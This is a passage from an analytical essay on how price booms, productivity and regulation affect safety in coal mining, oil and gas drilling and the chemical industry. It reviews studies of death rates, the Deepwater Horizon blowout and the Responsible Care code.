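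They suggest that mines work more intensively when prices are high and rush to reopen medium-sized sites that had been closed and kept on basic maintenance. This could explain the threshold. A closed site stays closed until the price covers its costs, and then its owner wants it running quickly, perhaps with equipment that has stood idle for years. If so, a boom may do little harm to safety until prices reach the threshold and much more harm above it, and an average effect per 1% of price would not show this.

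The Chilean evidence is weaker than the American evidence in two respects. Arratia-Solar and Paredes relate the copper price to the number of deaths, which would rise with employment even if the work were no more dangerous. And Chile is the world's largest copper producer, so trouble in its mines can raise the world price, whereas trouble at one American mine cannot. The correlation also held mainly for the companies' direct employees, while deaths among contractors did not vary with the price. This is odd, because if hurried reopening caused the deaths, one might expect contractors to have done some of that work and their deaths to have risen too.

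### Richer firms and busier years

According to Charles and colleagues' summary of earlier studies of firms, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found significantly higher injury rates at firms short of finance, and Rose (1990) found fewer accidents at more profitable airlines. In *Profitability and occupational injuries in U.S. underground coal mines*, Asfaw, Mark and Pana-Cryan also found fewer injuries where profits were higher, in an industry where both vary widely from mine to mine. But Ruhm (2000) and later economists found that injuries across the whole economy rise in booms.

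These results are compatible because they compare different things. Two coal mines in the same year face much the same coal price, so an hour of training costs each about the same in lost sales. If one has more cash, it can buy better equipment and should be safer. In a boom, both mines have more cash, but an hour of training also costs both more in lost sales. Charles and colleagues found both effects in the same mines, which is the best evidence for this explanation.

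Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied production pressure in a setting where demand may not have changed. They found that companies that only just met investors' earnings expectations had higher injury rates than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. A company well ahead of its target has little reason to rush, and one far behind may gain nothing by it, but managers who are slightly short near the end of the quarter can still make up the difference by speeding up production. This suggests that even a slow-growing firm can cut corners on safety if a deadline or target is within reach.

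Longer-lasting growth may have similar effects. Hummels, Munch and Xiang (2016) found that higher export demand led to more injuries and sickness among workers. Metal prices go up and down, but the rise in demand they studied was permanent, so the harm is apparently not limited to firms rushing to benefit from high prices before they fall. However, they attribute the harm mainly to employees working harder, not to employers spending less on safety.

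### The coal death rate since 1900

Price booms last a few years, but the death rate among American coal miners has fallen over more than a century. MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* records 1,489 deaths at work among 448,581 miners in 1900 and 8 among 62,246 in 2025. The 2025 death rate per miner was about 4% of the 1900 rate.

A single explosion can distort one year's figure, so the rates below use MSHA's counts summed over five-year periods.

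| | Average number of miners | Deaths in five years | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900–1904 | 522,000 | 8,708 | 3.3 |
| 1926–1930 | 700,000 | 10,891 | 3.1 |
| 1948–1952 | 464,000 | 3,560 | 1.5 |
| 1965–1969 | 140,000 | 1,228 | 1.8 |
| 1975–1979 | 240,000 | 685 | 0.57 |
| 1996–2000 | 120,000 | 171 | 0.29 |
| 2021–2025 | 65,000 | 49 | 0.15 |

The decline was uneven. The workforce nearly doubled between 1900 and 1923, and even in the late 1920s the death rate was only slightly lower than at the start of the century. Federal law barely regulated coal mines in those years, although many states had their own inspectors. Deaths mostly rose with employment, much as boiler explosions had risen with steamboat traffic in the 1830s.

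The death rate had halved by about 1950 but then stopped falling for nearly two decades. Employment fell by almost three-quarters between 1950 and 1969 as machines replaced miners. The miners who remained each produced far more coal but were no safer. This is the clearest sign in the series that productivity growth does not improve safety on its own, at least when measured by deaths per worker.

Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, the number of miners grew by about 70% while the death rate fell by about two-thirds, the fastest improvement in the table. The main change in regulation was the Coal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1969, which followed an explosion that killed 78 miners in 1968. Gowrisankaran and colleagues list it as one of several laws that disasters prompted. An explosion that killed more than 100 miners in 1951 led to the Act of 1952, and a fire that killed 91 in 1972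 led to the Act of 1977. The 1969 and 1977 Acts together created MSHA.

The timing makes stricter regulation a strong candidate, but other causes probably contributed. Surface mines are much safer than underground ones, and American coal mining was moving to the surface. MSHA's figures include office workers from 1973, which lowers the rate, but it had already fallen to 0.96 per 1,000 in 1972. The 1952 Act had no comparable effect, so a federal law was evidently not enough by itself.

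Working methods changed too. Gowrisankaran and colleagues explain that in the early twentieth century, each miner worked in his own "room" and dug away the coal that held up the roof. The remaining coal became easier to dig as it took more of the weight. Miners were paid by how much coal they produced, so they had a reason to stay as long as they dared, and skilled miners learned to judge from the sounds of the roof when it was about to fall. Mines no longer work this way. It is unclear how much of the century's improvement came from new methods and how much from law or the shift to surface mines.

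The series counts deaths per worker, so it doesn't adjust for how many days miners worked. The death rate fell from 3.3 per 1,000 in 1929 to 2.0 in 1933, then rose to 2.8 by 1942. Miners worked fewer days in the Depression and more during the war, so the rise doesn't by itself show that safety worsened with prosperity.

The latest figures do not come from a boom. The injury rate for all mining fell to a ten-year low of 1.74 per 200,000 hours in 2025, as the American president pushed for more coal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mining Injury Rate Hit Low in 2025 During Coal Production Push* (2026). But the number of coal miners fell by about 7% that year, so the push had not yet produced much growth in work. Deaths outside coal rose from 18 to 25, according to MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025*, which also covers stone, sand and gravel. Numbers that small can easily change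 that much by chance.

### What extra safety costs in coal

Gowrisankaran and colleagues used data from underground coal mines for 2000 to 2014 to test more directly whether safety and productivity go together, as the long decline in deaths might suggest. In their model, a mine divides its labour between digging coal and preventing accidents. If accidents become more expensive, the mine moves labour from digging to prevention, so both accidents and output per hour should fall.

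The study covers five disasters, each with at least five deaths. It excludes the mines where they happened, because the damage itself would have cut those mines' output. The disasters made future accidents more expensive for other mines in the same state. Public anger was one likely reason, since another accident would look more like negligence and might lead to harsher penalties. MSHA did not visit these other mines more often, so extra inspections were not the reason.

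In the second year after a disaster, productivity fell 11%, accidents that caused no death or permanent disability fell 18%, and deaths fell 80%. The number of coal mining managers and supervisors in the state rose by more than 40%, which suggests that mines hired people to oversee safety rather than only telling existing crews to slow down.

The 80% estimate is probably too high. Deaths were already unusually low in some of the quarters before the disasters, so other causes may have contributed, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues urge caution about the size of the effect. The productivity result is more convincing because productivity showed no such change beforehand. All of these estimates depend on only five disasters.

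They also compare the cost of the extra safety with its value. To make up for the lost productivity, a mine would have to pay for about 12% more hours, which comes to $4.84 for each hour previously worked. The fall in deaths is worth $1.69 an hour if a life is worth $6.5 million, a middle figure from studies of the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The fall in less serious accidents is worth another $0.24. The extra safety therefore cost about two and a half times its estimated value. It would break even only if a life were worth around $18 million.

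Li (2020), in *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity*, estimated the same tradeoff between safety and output using a 2006 law that introduced fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. After a coal mine received such a fine, its injuries fell by 20% and its productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Mines may receive these fines after an unusually bad period, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But both studies find that mines gave up output when they became safer.

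The estimates cover only the last and most expensive precautions, added after a century of cheaper ones, so they don't show that the safety laws as a whole weren't worth their cost. They do show why a mining company might be tempted to drop those precautions when coal becomes more valuable, since the company keeps the extra output and its workers bear much of the extra risk.

Some safety improvements reduce output little or not at all. After a single death at a mine, inspections there rose by 31% and less serious accidents later fell by 14%, with no measurable loss of productivity. Comparisons between mines also suggest that safety and productivity can be compatible. Grayson (2002), in *Safety vs. productivity and other factors in US underground coal mines*, found that larger mines were generally more productive but had more severe injuries in 1996. Within each of the medium, large and very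 large size groups, however, more productive mines had less severe injuries, with modest correlations of −0.26 to −0.43. Good managers or better equipment could improve both safety and productivity.

Safety and productivity can therefore both improve over the long run even if there is a trade-off between them at any given time. For example, a crew with an eight-hour shift might spend one hour checking the roof and seven hours digging one ton an hour, producing 7 tons. Without the check it would produce 8 tons, but with a higher risk of a roof fall. If the mine then gets a machine that digs five tons an hour and has a steel canopy over the operator, the crew produces 35 tons with the check and 40 without it. Either way, the crew is safer and more productive than before, but skipping the check still produces more coal and increases the risk.

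The check also means giving up five tons now instead of one. Productivity growth can raise the opportunity cost of safety just as a higher price does, even while the new machinery makes the work less dangerous. American underground coal mines had no such growth from 2000 to 2014. Productivity and accident rates both fell, and some analysts blame regulation for part of the lost productivity, though harder-to-reach coal would also have lowered it.

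## Oil and gas drilling in the boom years

Between 2003 and 2013, while coal mines were becoming less productive, American oil and gas companies doubled their workforce and ran 71% more drilling rigs. They also faced less outside supervision than mines did. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, has no safety standard specific to oil and gas extraction, so it relies on general rules. The Center for Public Integrity examined 552 accidents in the industry and found that OSHA's initial penalties averaged $16,813, which the agency later cut by 30% on average. Drilling on land is therefore an example of fast growth under light outside regulation. Offshore drilling before 2010 was closer to self-regulation, because the government relied heavily on practices the industry had written for itself.

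### More deaths, lower death rate

Two studies from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, seem to disagree about how drilling booms affect workers' death rates. *Fatalities Among Oil and Gas Extraction Workers* (Mode and Conway, 2008) found that the death rate rose and fell with the number of active rigs between 1993 and 2006, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Occupational Fatalities During the Oil and Gas Boom* (Mason, Retzer and colleagues, 2015) found that deaths rose 27.6% between 2003 and 2013 while the death rate fell 36.3%.

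If deaths rise to 1.276 times their old level while the workforce doubles, the death rate falls by about 36%, to 0.638 times its old level (1.276 ÷ 2). At the 2003 rate, a doubled workforce would have had about 170 deaths in 2013. The official count was 112, according to Inside Energy's *Oil and Gas Worker Deaths Rise in 2014* (2015).

The 36.3% decline comes from a trend line fitted to all eleven years. The raw rate fell 34%, from 29.0 to 19.1 deaths per 100,000 workers, but the 2013 rate was unusually low. The average rate for the last three years was 27% lower than for the first three.

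The correlation with rigs could arise even if each rig is as safe as before. The industry also employs people who tend existing wells or work in offices, and many of them keep their jobs when rigs stop. In a busy year, a larger share of the workforce is therefore on or near a rig, which can raise deaths per worker. Mode and Conway's yearly figures can be used to calculate deaths per rig as well as per worker.

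| Average number of active rigs | Years | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Deaths per 100 rigs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2,000 | 1998–2000, 2002 | 21 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 to 2,200 | 1993–1996, 2003 | 26 | 4.2 |
| Over 2,300 | 1997, 2001, 2004–2006 | 29 | 3.8 |

Workers were about a third more likely to die in the busiest years than in the quietest, but deaths per rig were almost the same. The counts include workover rigs, which repair existing wells or increase their output. The number of rigs is a rough measure of exposure because crews may work longer hours in a boom. Even so, deaths per rig should have risen if companies had been dropping precautions on a large scale in busy years.

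Drilling became safer from 2003 to 2013, whether deaths are measured per worker or per rig. Deaths per rig fell by about 25%, less than deaths per worker, because companies employed more people for each rig. The death rate still followed the business cycle. It dropped from 25.2 to 16.1 per 100,000 workers in the recession year of 2009, then rose to 24.6 in 2010.

### Newer rigs and fewer crushed workers

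Mason and colleagues also split the death rate by cause.

| Cause of death | Change in death rate, 2003–2013 | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with objects or equipment | −60.8% | Yes |
| Transport | −28.1% | Yes |
| Fires and explosions | −41.3% | No |
| Harmful substances or environments | −42.6% | No |
| Falls | +26.8% | No |

Deaths from contact with objects, which newer rigs should help prevent, account for nearly half of the overall fall in the raw rate. Workers on older rigs handle heavy steel pipe at close range, while newer rigs use a hydraulic catwalk to lift the pipe to the rig floor and powered tongs to screw the sections together. *Injury Rates on New and Old Technology Oil and Gas Rigs* (Blackley, Retzer and colleagues, 2014) compared the two kinds of rig at the largest American onshore drilling contractor, and Mason and colleagues cite it as finding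 fewer nonfatal injuries on automated rigs. One of its authors worked for a drilling company, and a contractor may put its best crews on its best rigs. Newer rigs are still the best-supported explanation, because the timing and the type of death both fit.

Companies bought these rigs partly because they drill faster, much as railroads bought automatic couplers partly because the couplers paid for themselves. A boom gives companies the cash and the motive to buy such machines. New rigs can't explain the fall in transport deaths, though, since most of those deaths happen on roads.

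The rise in deaths from falls is probably noise, because fewer than ten workers died that way in seven of the eleven years. A later study by the same group, *Occupational Fatalities Resulting from Falls in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* (2017), used OSHA investigations from 2005 to 2014 and found a decline of 6.3% a year, which was also not significant. Regulations required fall protection in 54 of the 63 deaths it studied. Of the 24 workers known to have been wearing it, 15 had not attached their harness to an anchor, and nobody had made sure that they did.

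### Inexperience, long hours and contractors

Mode and Conway suggested that booms bring in inexperienced workers, lengthen working hours and return older rigs to service. They had no data to test any of these suggestions.

Inexperience plausibly contributed to the deaths. In 2003–2006, 28% of the workers who died had been with their employer for less than a year. Mode and Conway did not have the share of all workers who were equally new, which is needed to tell whether new workers were at greater risk. CDC's *Oil and Gas Workers Count* reports that in 2017, nearly 25% of contractors' employees had a year or less in the job, compared with 5% at operators, the companies that hold the leases. If the workforce in 2003–2006 was similar, just under a fifth of it was new, so new workers died somewhat more often than their numbers would predict. This comparison is rough because the data are about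 a decade apart. In metal mines, where the data are better, injuries after a price rise also increased more among recent hires.

The same figures help explain why crews are short of experience in a boom. In 2020, operators cut 8% of their jobs and contractors cut 33%. Many of the experienced workers contractors lay off in a slump have presumably found other work by the time drilling picks up.

The effect of long hours is harder to assess because the death rates are per worker, not per hour worked. Crews often work 8- or 12-hour shifts for one or two weeks without a day off and then drive home on rural roads. Drivers who only service wells don't have to count time spent waiting at a well toward their legal limit on hours. Fatigue must kill some workers, but the transport death rate fell during the boom, so whatever made travel safer must have outweighed any effect of longer hours.

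Contractors do most of the dangerous work. From 2003 to 2013, drilling contractors had 44.6 deaths per 100,000 workers a year and well-servicing companies 27.9, compared with 11.6 at operators. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* (Parasram, Socias-Morales and Reichard, 2024) found that contractors reported more than 90% of the industry's amputations, eye losses and hospitalizations from 2015 to mid-2022 but employed only about 70% of its workers. Operators hire contractors for the riskiest jobs, so these figures don't show that using contractors makes the work more dangerous.

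The workforce shifted slightly toward the more dangerous types of company, so a change in the mix does not explain the falling death rate. If the three types had kept the same shares of the workforce, the raw rate would have fallen by about 38% instead of 34%. Jobs within each type of company may also have changed, but no figures exist to check that.

### Deaths since 2013

The improvement did not continue smoothly, as deaths rose from 112 in 2013 to 144 in 2014. Inside Energy reported that they had risen faster than employment. The oil price then collapsed. *Fatalities in Oil and Gas Extraction Database* (Wingate, Ramirez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts below for 2014–2019, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal occupational injuries in private sector mining, quarrying, and oil and gas* gives the later ones.

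| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 144 | 89 | 63 | 81 | 94 | 104 | 44 | 58 | 83 | 78 |
| Deaths per 100 drilling rigs | 7.8 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 | | | | |

Construction Dive reported 92 deaths in mining, oil and gas combined in 2024, or 13.8 per 100,000 full-time workers. The rate in 2022 was 16.6, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

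In a database of deaths that Wingate and colleagues built, the number per 100 rigs doubled between 2014 and 2019. They suggest that high demand may have made work less safe, or that each rig may have drilled more, so that fewer rigs did the same amount of work. The database may also have missed fewer deaths as it matured. It held 49 fatal injuries for 2017, when the official census had 81, and 89 for 2019, when the census had 104. Using the census, the rate rose about 40% from 2014 to 2019, and more efficient rigs could account for much of that. The rate is also unreliable when drilling slows, because wells that are already producing still need workers. It peaked in 2016, when most rigs had stopped.

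Nonfatal injury rates look much better but are harder to believe. *Oil and Gas Extraction*, a page from the same institute, reports 3.3 injuries per 100 full-time workers at drilling companies in 2010 and 1.9 at well-servicing companies, compared with an average of 3.5 for all private industry. Yet oil and gas workers were about seven times as likely as other workers to die on the job. Accidents with heavy machinery may be more lethal, but under-reporting is another obvious possibility. *Summary of Occupational Incidents* (2025), from the drilling contractors' own association, IADC, reports slightly lower incident rates in 2024 despite higher demand for rigs. This is welcome but weak evidence of safer work, because injuries may be under-reported.

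### Offshore rules before Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The deaths made up about a tenth of the industry's total for that year, so a reader of the national fatality figures could easily miss the worst oil spill in American waters.

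The Minerals Management Service, the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which President Obama appointed, concluded in *Deep Water* that the revenue gave the agency a reason to promote drilling, which conflicted with its safety duties. The agency's resources and expertise also fell behind as companies increased output and became able to drill in deeper water, where a blowout is much harder to stop.

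The agency relied on recommended drilling practices published by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. It copied many of them into federal rules and left others voluntary. One voluntary practice, issued in 1993, described a safety management system, a set of procedures for identifying hazards, controlling changes to a company's plans, training staff and auditing the company's own work. In 2009 the agency proposed making parts of it compulsory. The institute objected, and BP wrote that the industry's safety statistics showed the voluntary programmes were working.

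The commission thought the institute was badly placed to set safety standards because it also lobbied against costly regulation. An industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the lowest common denominator. Neither federal rules nor the industry's written practices required a negative pressure test or included guidance on interpreting one. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside a well before leaving it and watches whether anything flows in. At Macondo, the test clearly indicated that the cement had not sealed the well, but the crew explained the result away.

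### Time and money at the Macondo well

By the day of the blowout, the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Each extra day cost BP about $1 million. This daily cost resembles the opportunity cost of safety in a mine, but it arose because the project was late and would have existed without a boom.

The commission listed nine decisions that increased risk, most of which saved time. BP used six centralizers, devices that keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, although modeling by Halliburton, the cementing contractor, had indicated a need for 21. BP also sent home a crew on hand to check the cement. The commission criticized BP for having no reliable way to notice when a series of time-saving choices, each defensible on its own, added up to a serious danger. It did not claim that anyone had knowingly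 put money ahead of lives, and its chief counsel said he had found no such case.

In its own investigation, published in September 2010, BP described a chain of failures involving several companies. It criticised Halliburton's cement and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well. It also criticised the crew of Transocean, the rig's owner, for not noticing oil and gas entering the well. BP accepted that its own staff shared responsibility for misreading the pressure test, but argued that extra centralizers would probably have made no difference, because the oil came up inside the casing and not around it. None of the report's eight key findings concerned cost or schedule. In 2014, a federal judge took a harsher view than the commission. He found BP grossly negligent, assigned it 67% of the fault, and wrote that it had made its decisions mainly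 to save time and money.

The commission and the industry disagreed most over whether the problem was wider than BP. The American Petroleum Institute said the commission was casting doubt on an entire industry because of a single incident. Executives of Exxon, Shell and Chevron had told Congress that they would have designed the well differently. The commission replied that the causes were systemic, since Halliburton and Transocean worked for oil companies throughout the Gulf. The other companies' plans for a large spill also looked much like BP's, and several plans, including BP's, discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. BP may well have drilled less carefully than its rivals, but their spill plans suggest that they had not thought seriously about a major blowout either, and no regulator had made them do so.

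On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work. BP had similarly mistaken a good injury record for evidence of safe operations before the Texas City explosion five years earlier.

### What changed offshore

The Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service and gave safety enforcement to a separate bureau. In October 2010 it made the 1993 recommended practice compulsory, requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management system. A second rule in 2013 gave workers the authority to stop dangerous work and required outside auditors.

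The commission also recommended that the industry create a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's peer inspections, and said it should be independent of the American Petroleum Institute because that body lobbies for the industry. In 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety, but set it up inside the American Petroleum Institute. The center shares lessons between companies and accredits the firms that carry out the compulsory audits, and operators still pay the firms that audit them.

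Evidence that these changes worked is thin. The American Petroleum Institute's *Workplace Safety Report* gives an offshore rate of 0.5 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2024, against 0.7 for all exploration and production. But BP's rig also had an excellent injury record before the blowout, so a low injury rate doesn't show that the risk of a blowout is low. The center publishes yearly safety figures, but its members supply the data. A National Academies review in 2023 found real but uneven progress since the blowout, and gaps in the data needed to judge the risk of another one.

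The Gulf of Mexico has had no blowout comparable to Deepwater Horizon since 2010. Companies had been drilling in its deep water on a large scale for roughly twenty years by then, and that was the only disaster of its size. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of having no other in the sixteen years since would still be about 45%.

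## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

The American chemical industry offers better evidence of how well industry safety codes work in general than one disaster in the Gulf of Mexico does. Only some chemical companies adopted the industry's code, Responsible Care, so economists can compare their plants with those of companies that didn't.

Comparing members with non-members is the closest available test of self-regulation, but it doesn't test the effect of fast growth. Chemical manufacturing was already an old industry when the code began, with a trade association dating from 1872, and none of the studies tests whether members took less care in busy years. Because federal safety and pollution laws applied to both groups, the comparison shows what a voluntary code adds to the law, which may differ from what the code would achieve alone.

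### A code without inspectors

On December 3, 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008). Insurers became wary of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. A Dow vice president later recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer if another firm had an accident.

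The code began in Canada in the mid-1980s, as Gunningham (1994) recounts in *Policing Pollution*. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in 1989. Every member had to accept the code or leave. By the late 1990s the association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output.

According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members signed up to ten guiding principles and six detailed codes covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with local communities. Together these contained more than 100 management practices, which specified the procedures firms should have and the specialists they should employ but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing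 reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to check it. The association's policy was to remove firms that persistently ignored the code, but it had removed none when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The main pressure came from other chief executives, who met regularly and could embarrass those whose firms lagged behind.

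Responsible Care members were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. To test this, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 of their facilities in 1992 with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information.

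### Who joins

Between 1988 and 2001, Responsible Care members' plants had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation of their 2013 study. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that the code made plants more dangerous.

A likelier explanation is that firms with more dangerous plants joined. King and Lenox found that members were larger and better known than other chemical firms, measuring name recognition by asking business students which companies they recognised. Members also operated in dirtier branches of the industry, and their plants emitted more toxic pollution than other plants of the same size in the same branch.

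Selection could also make the code look more effective than it is. A firm that had already decided to replace its old equipment might join to get credit for it, and the code would then appear to have caused an improvement that would have happened anyway. The studies of Responsible Care differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### Pollution at member plants

King and Lenox studied pollution because accidents are too rare to judge a single firm by. They used federal emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of industry. A facility that emitted more than predicted counted as a poor performer. They tested whether members improved on this measure faster than other firms.

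Members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for firms' size, visibility and starting performance. It was no longer significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, but that estimate of the code's effect depends on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

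The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members but by only about 2 at members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's benefits, though other causes could equally explain the faster reductions at non-members.

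Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised this study in a draft paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Among other things, they objected to the figures King and Lenox used to track changes in facilities' size. Facilities reported the ratio of each year's production to the previous year's, but inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

They dealt with the selection problem by using instruments. An instrument affects whether a firm joins but has no other influence on the outcome, so it makes some firms more likely to join for reasons unrelated to how clean they are. Suppose local politics in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow joins, and its plant in Louisiana becomes a member plant although nothing there has changed. If the code works,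 pollution in Louisiana should then fall. The argument fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. For firms with several plants, it uses the characteristics of a firm's other plants as instrumental variables. For the full sample, it uses trade association membership before the code existed and the participation rate in each branch of the industry. Member plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the code. Average emissions were falling by 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to about four years of reductions.

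Membership could plausibly increase pollution by reassuring the public and so reducing the pressure on a firm to clean up. But the size of the increase is uncertain. Most versions of the analysis in the earlier draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample, showed no effect, while a few showed a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution relative to plant size. It is safer to conclude that the code did not reduce members' pollution, since neither research team found any sign that it did.

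### Accidents at member plants

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found a more encouraging result for accidents. They matched federal accident records to 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that were "hazardous air pollutants". Federal law required firms to control these with the best technology in use, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. A firm that had to cut its emissions anyway could join at little extra cost and gain good publicity. The equipment that burns or absorbs fumes before they leave a plant has little effect on whether a tank bursts or a worker falls, so the instrument should affect accidents only through membership.

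The table gives their estimates of what would have happened at member plants without the code. The second row covers accidents involving breaches of safety rules related to the code, along with leaks, fires, explosions and other process safety failures.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the code | With the code | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
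| Code-related or process-safety accidents | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

There are good reasons to doubt that a code with no inspectors achieved a reduction as large as 69%. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, but the estimates imply that without the code they would have outnumbered those in the first row, which is impossible. The two rows come from separate models, and the contradiction shows how imprecise both are. The estimates also imply that without the code, member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members actually had. Members' plants were more hazardous, but probably not by that much.

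The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. There is also reason to doubt the instrument. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, firms with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. But in Li, Khanna and Vidovic's (2017) appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, which covers a later period, such firms were less likely to be members. Firms' reasons for joining may have changed, but the reversal makes the original explanation less convincing.

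Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which compares each member plant with non-member plants that have similar measured characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. The actual rate was 1.59, so it would have been 2.25 without the reduction, which implies a cut of about 30%. Matching can't adjust for unmeasured hazards, so it may understate the benefit if members' plants had more of them. Even so, the 30% estimate is more plausible than the 69% estimate.

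Any benefit may have been temporary. In a 2014 draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the code helped mainly in its early years, or that other firms caught up. The early effect may also have been smaller than it appeared, or absent.

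### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

An accident hurts the firm that has it. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The responsible firm's shares lost about 1% of their expected value in the following five days, and a further 2.6% if a worker died. An accident can also bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Routine pollution, by contrast, mostly harms people outside the firm, often slowly and in ways they can't trace to one plant, so the firm pays for little of the damage.

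The costs of reducing accidents and pollution also differ. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a firm can prevent many accidents through better management, and that workers will cooperate because their own safety is at stake. Reducing pollution usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. In their view, the code worked as an "attention correction device". A chief executive who had to sign a safety report and discuss it with rivals was more likely to notice problems the firm already had good reason to fix.

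This explanation is plausible, and it would make accidents a favourable case for self-regulation. But the contrast it explains is only as reliable as the accident result. The pollution and accident studies also used different instruments, so some of the contrast may come from their methods.

Self-interest also leads a firm to add precautions only until the next one would cost more than it would save the firm in expected accident losses. A boom probably raises the cost of precautions at a chemical plant, as it did in the mines, and the code did nothing to make accidents more expensive when orders were high.

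### Outside certification from 2005

Critics had long complained that nobody independent checked members' claims. In 2002 the association agreed to require third-party certification, which members had to obtain between 2005 and 2007 and renew every three years. The certifiers examined each member's system for managing safety and environmental risks.

If certification works, accidents at member plants should fall after 2005 relative to accidents at non-member plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made this comparison for 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. They found the same result in further analyses that accounted for firms' choice to join.

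The 2014 draft used a larger sample and included the yearly counts. Member facilities together averaged 3.2 accidents a year from 1995 to 2004 and 3.8 from 2005 to 2010, while other facilities went from 5.9 to 6.0. These counts show no improvement, but they are very small. Members averaged only 0.8 accidents per 100 facilities a year, and the draft's margin of error for the effect of certification runs from about 0.4 fewer to about 0.6 more, so certification could have halved the accident rate without the study detecting it.

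Another explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that preventing accidents was already in firms' own interest, so certifiers had little to add. If so, certification should do more to reduce pollution, which firms have less reason to cut on their own. An early draft by some of the same economists found that members' emissions fell after certification. But the published study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, covers 821 plants and found no discernible effect.

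Certification may have achieved so little because a certifier can confirm that a firm has a procedure for reducing emissions without checking whether emissions fell. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Free riding and the threat of law

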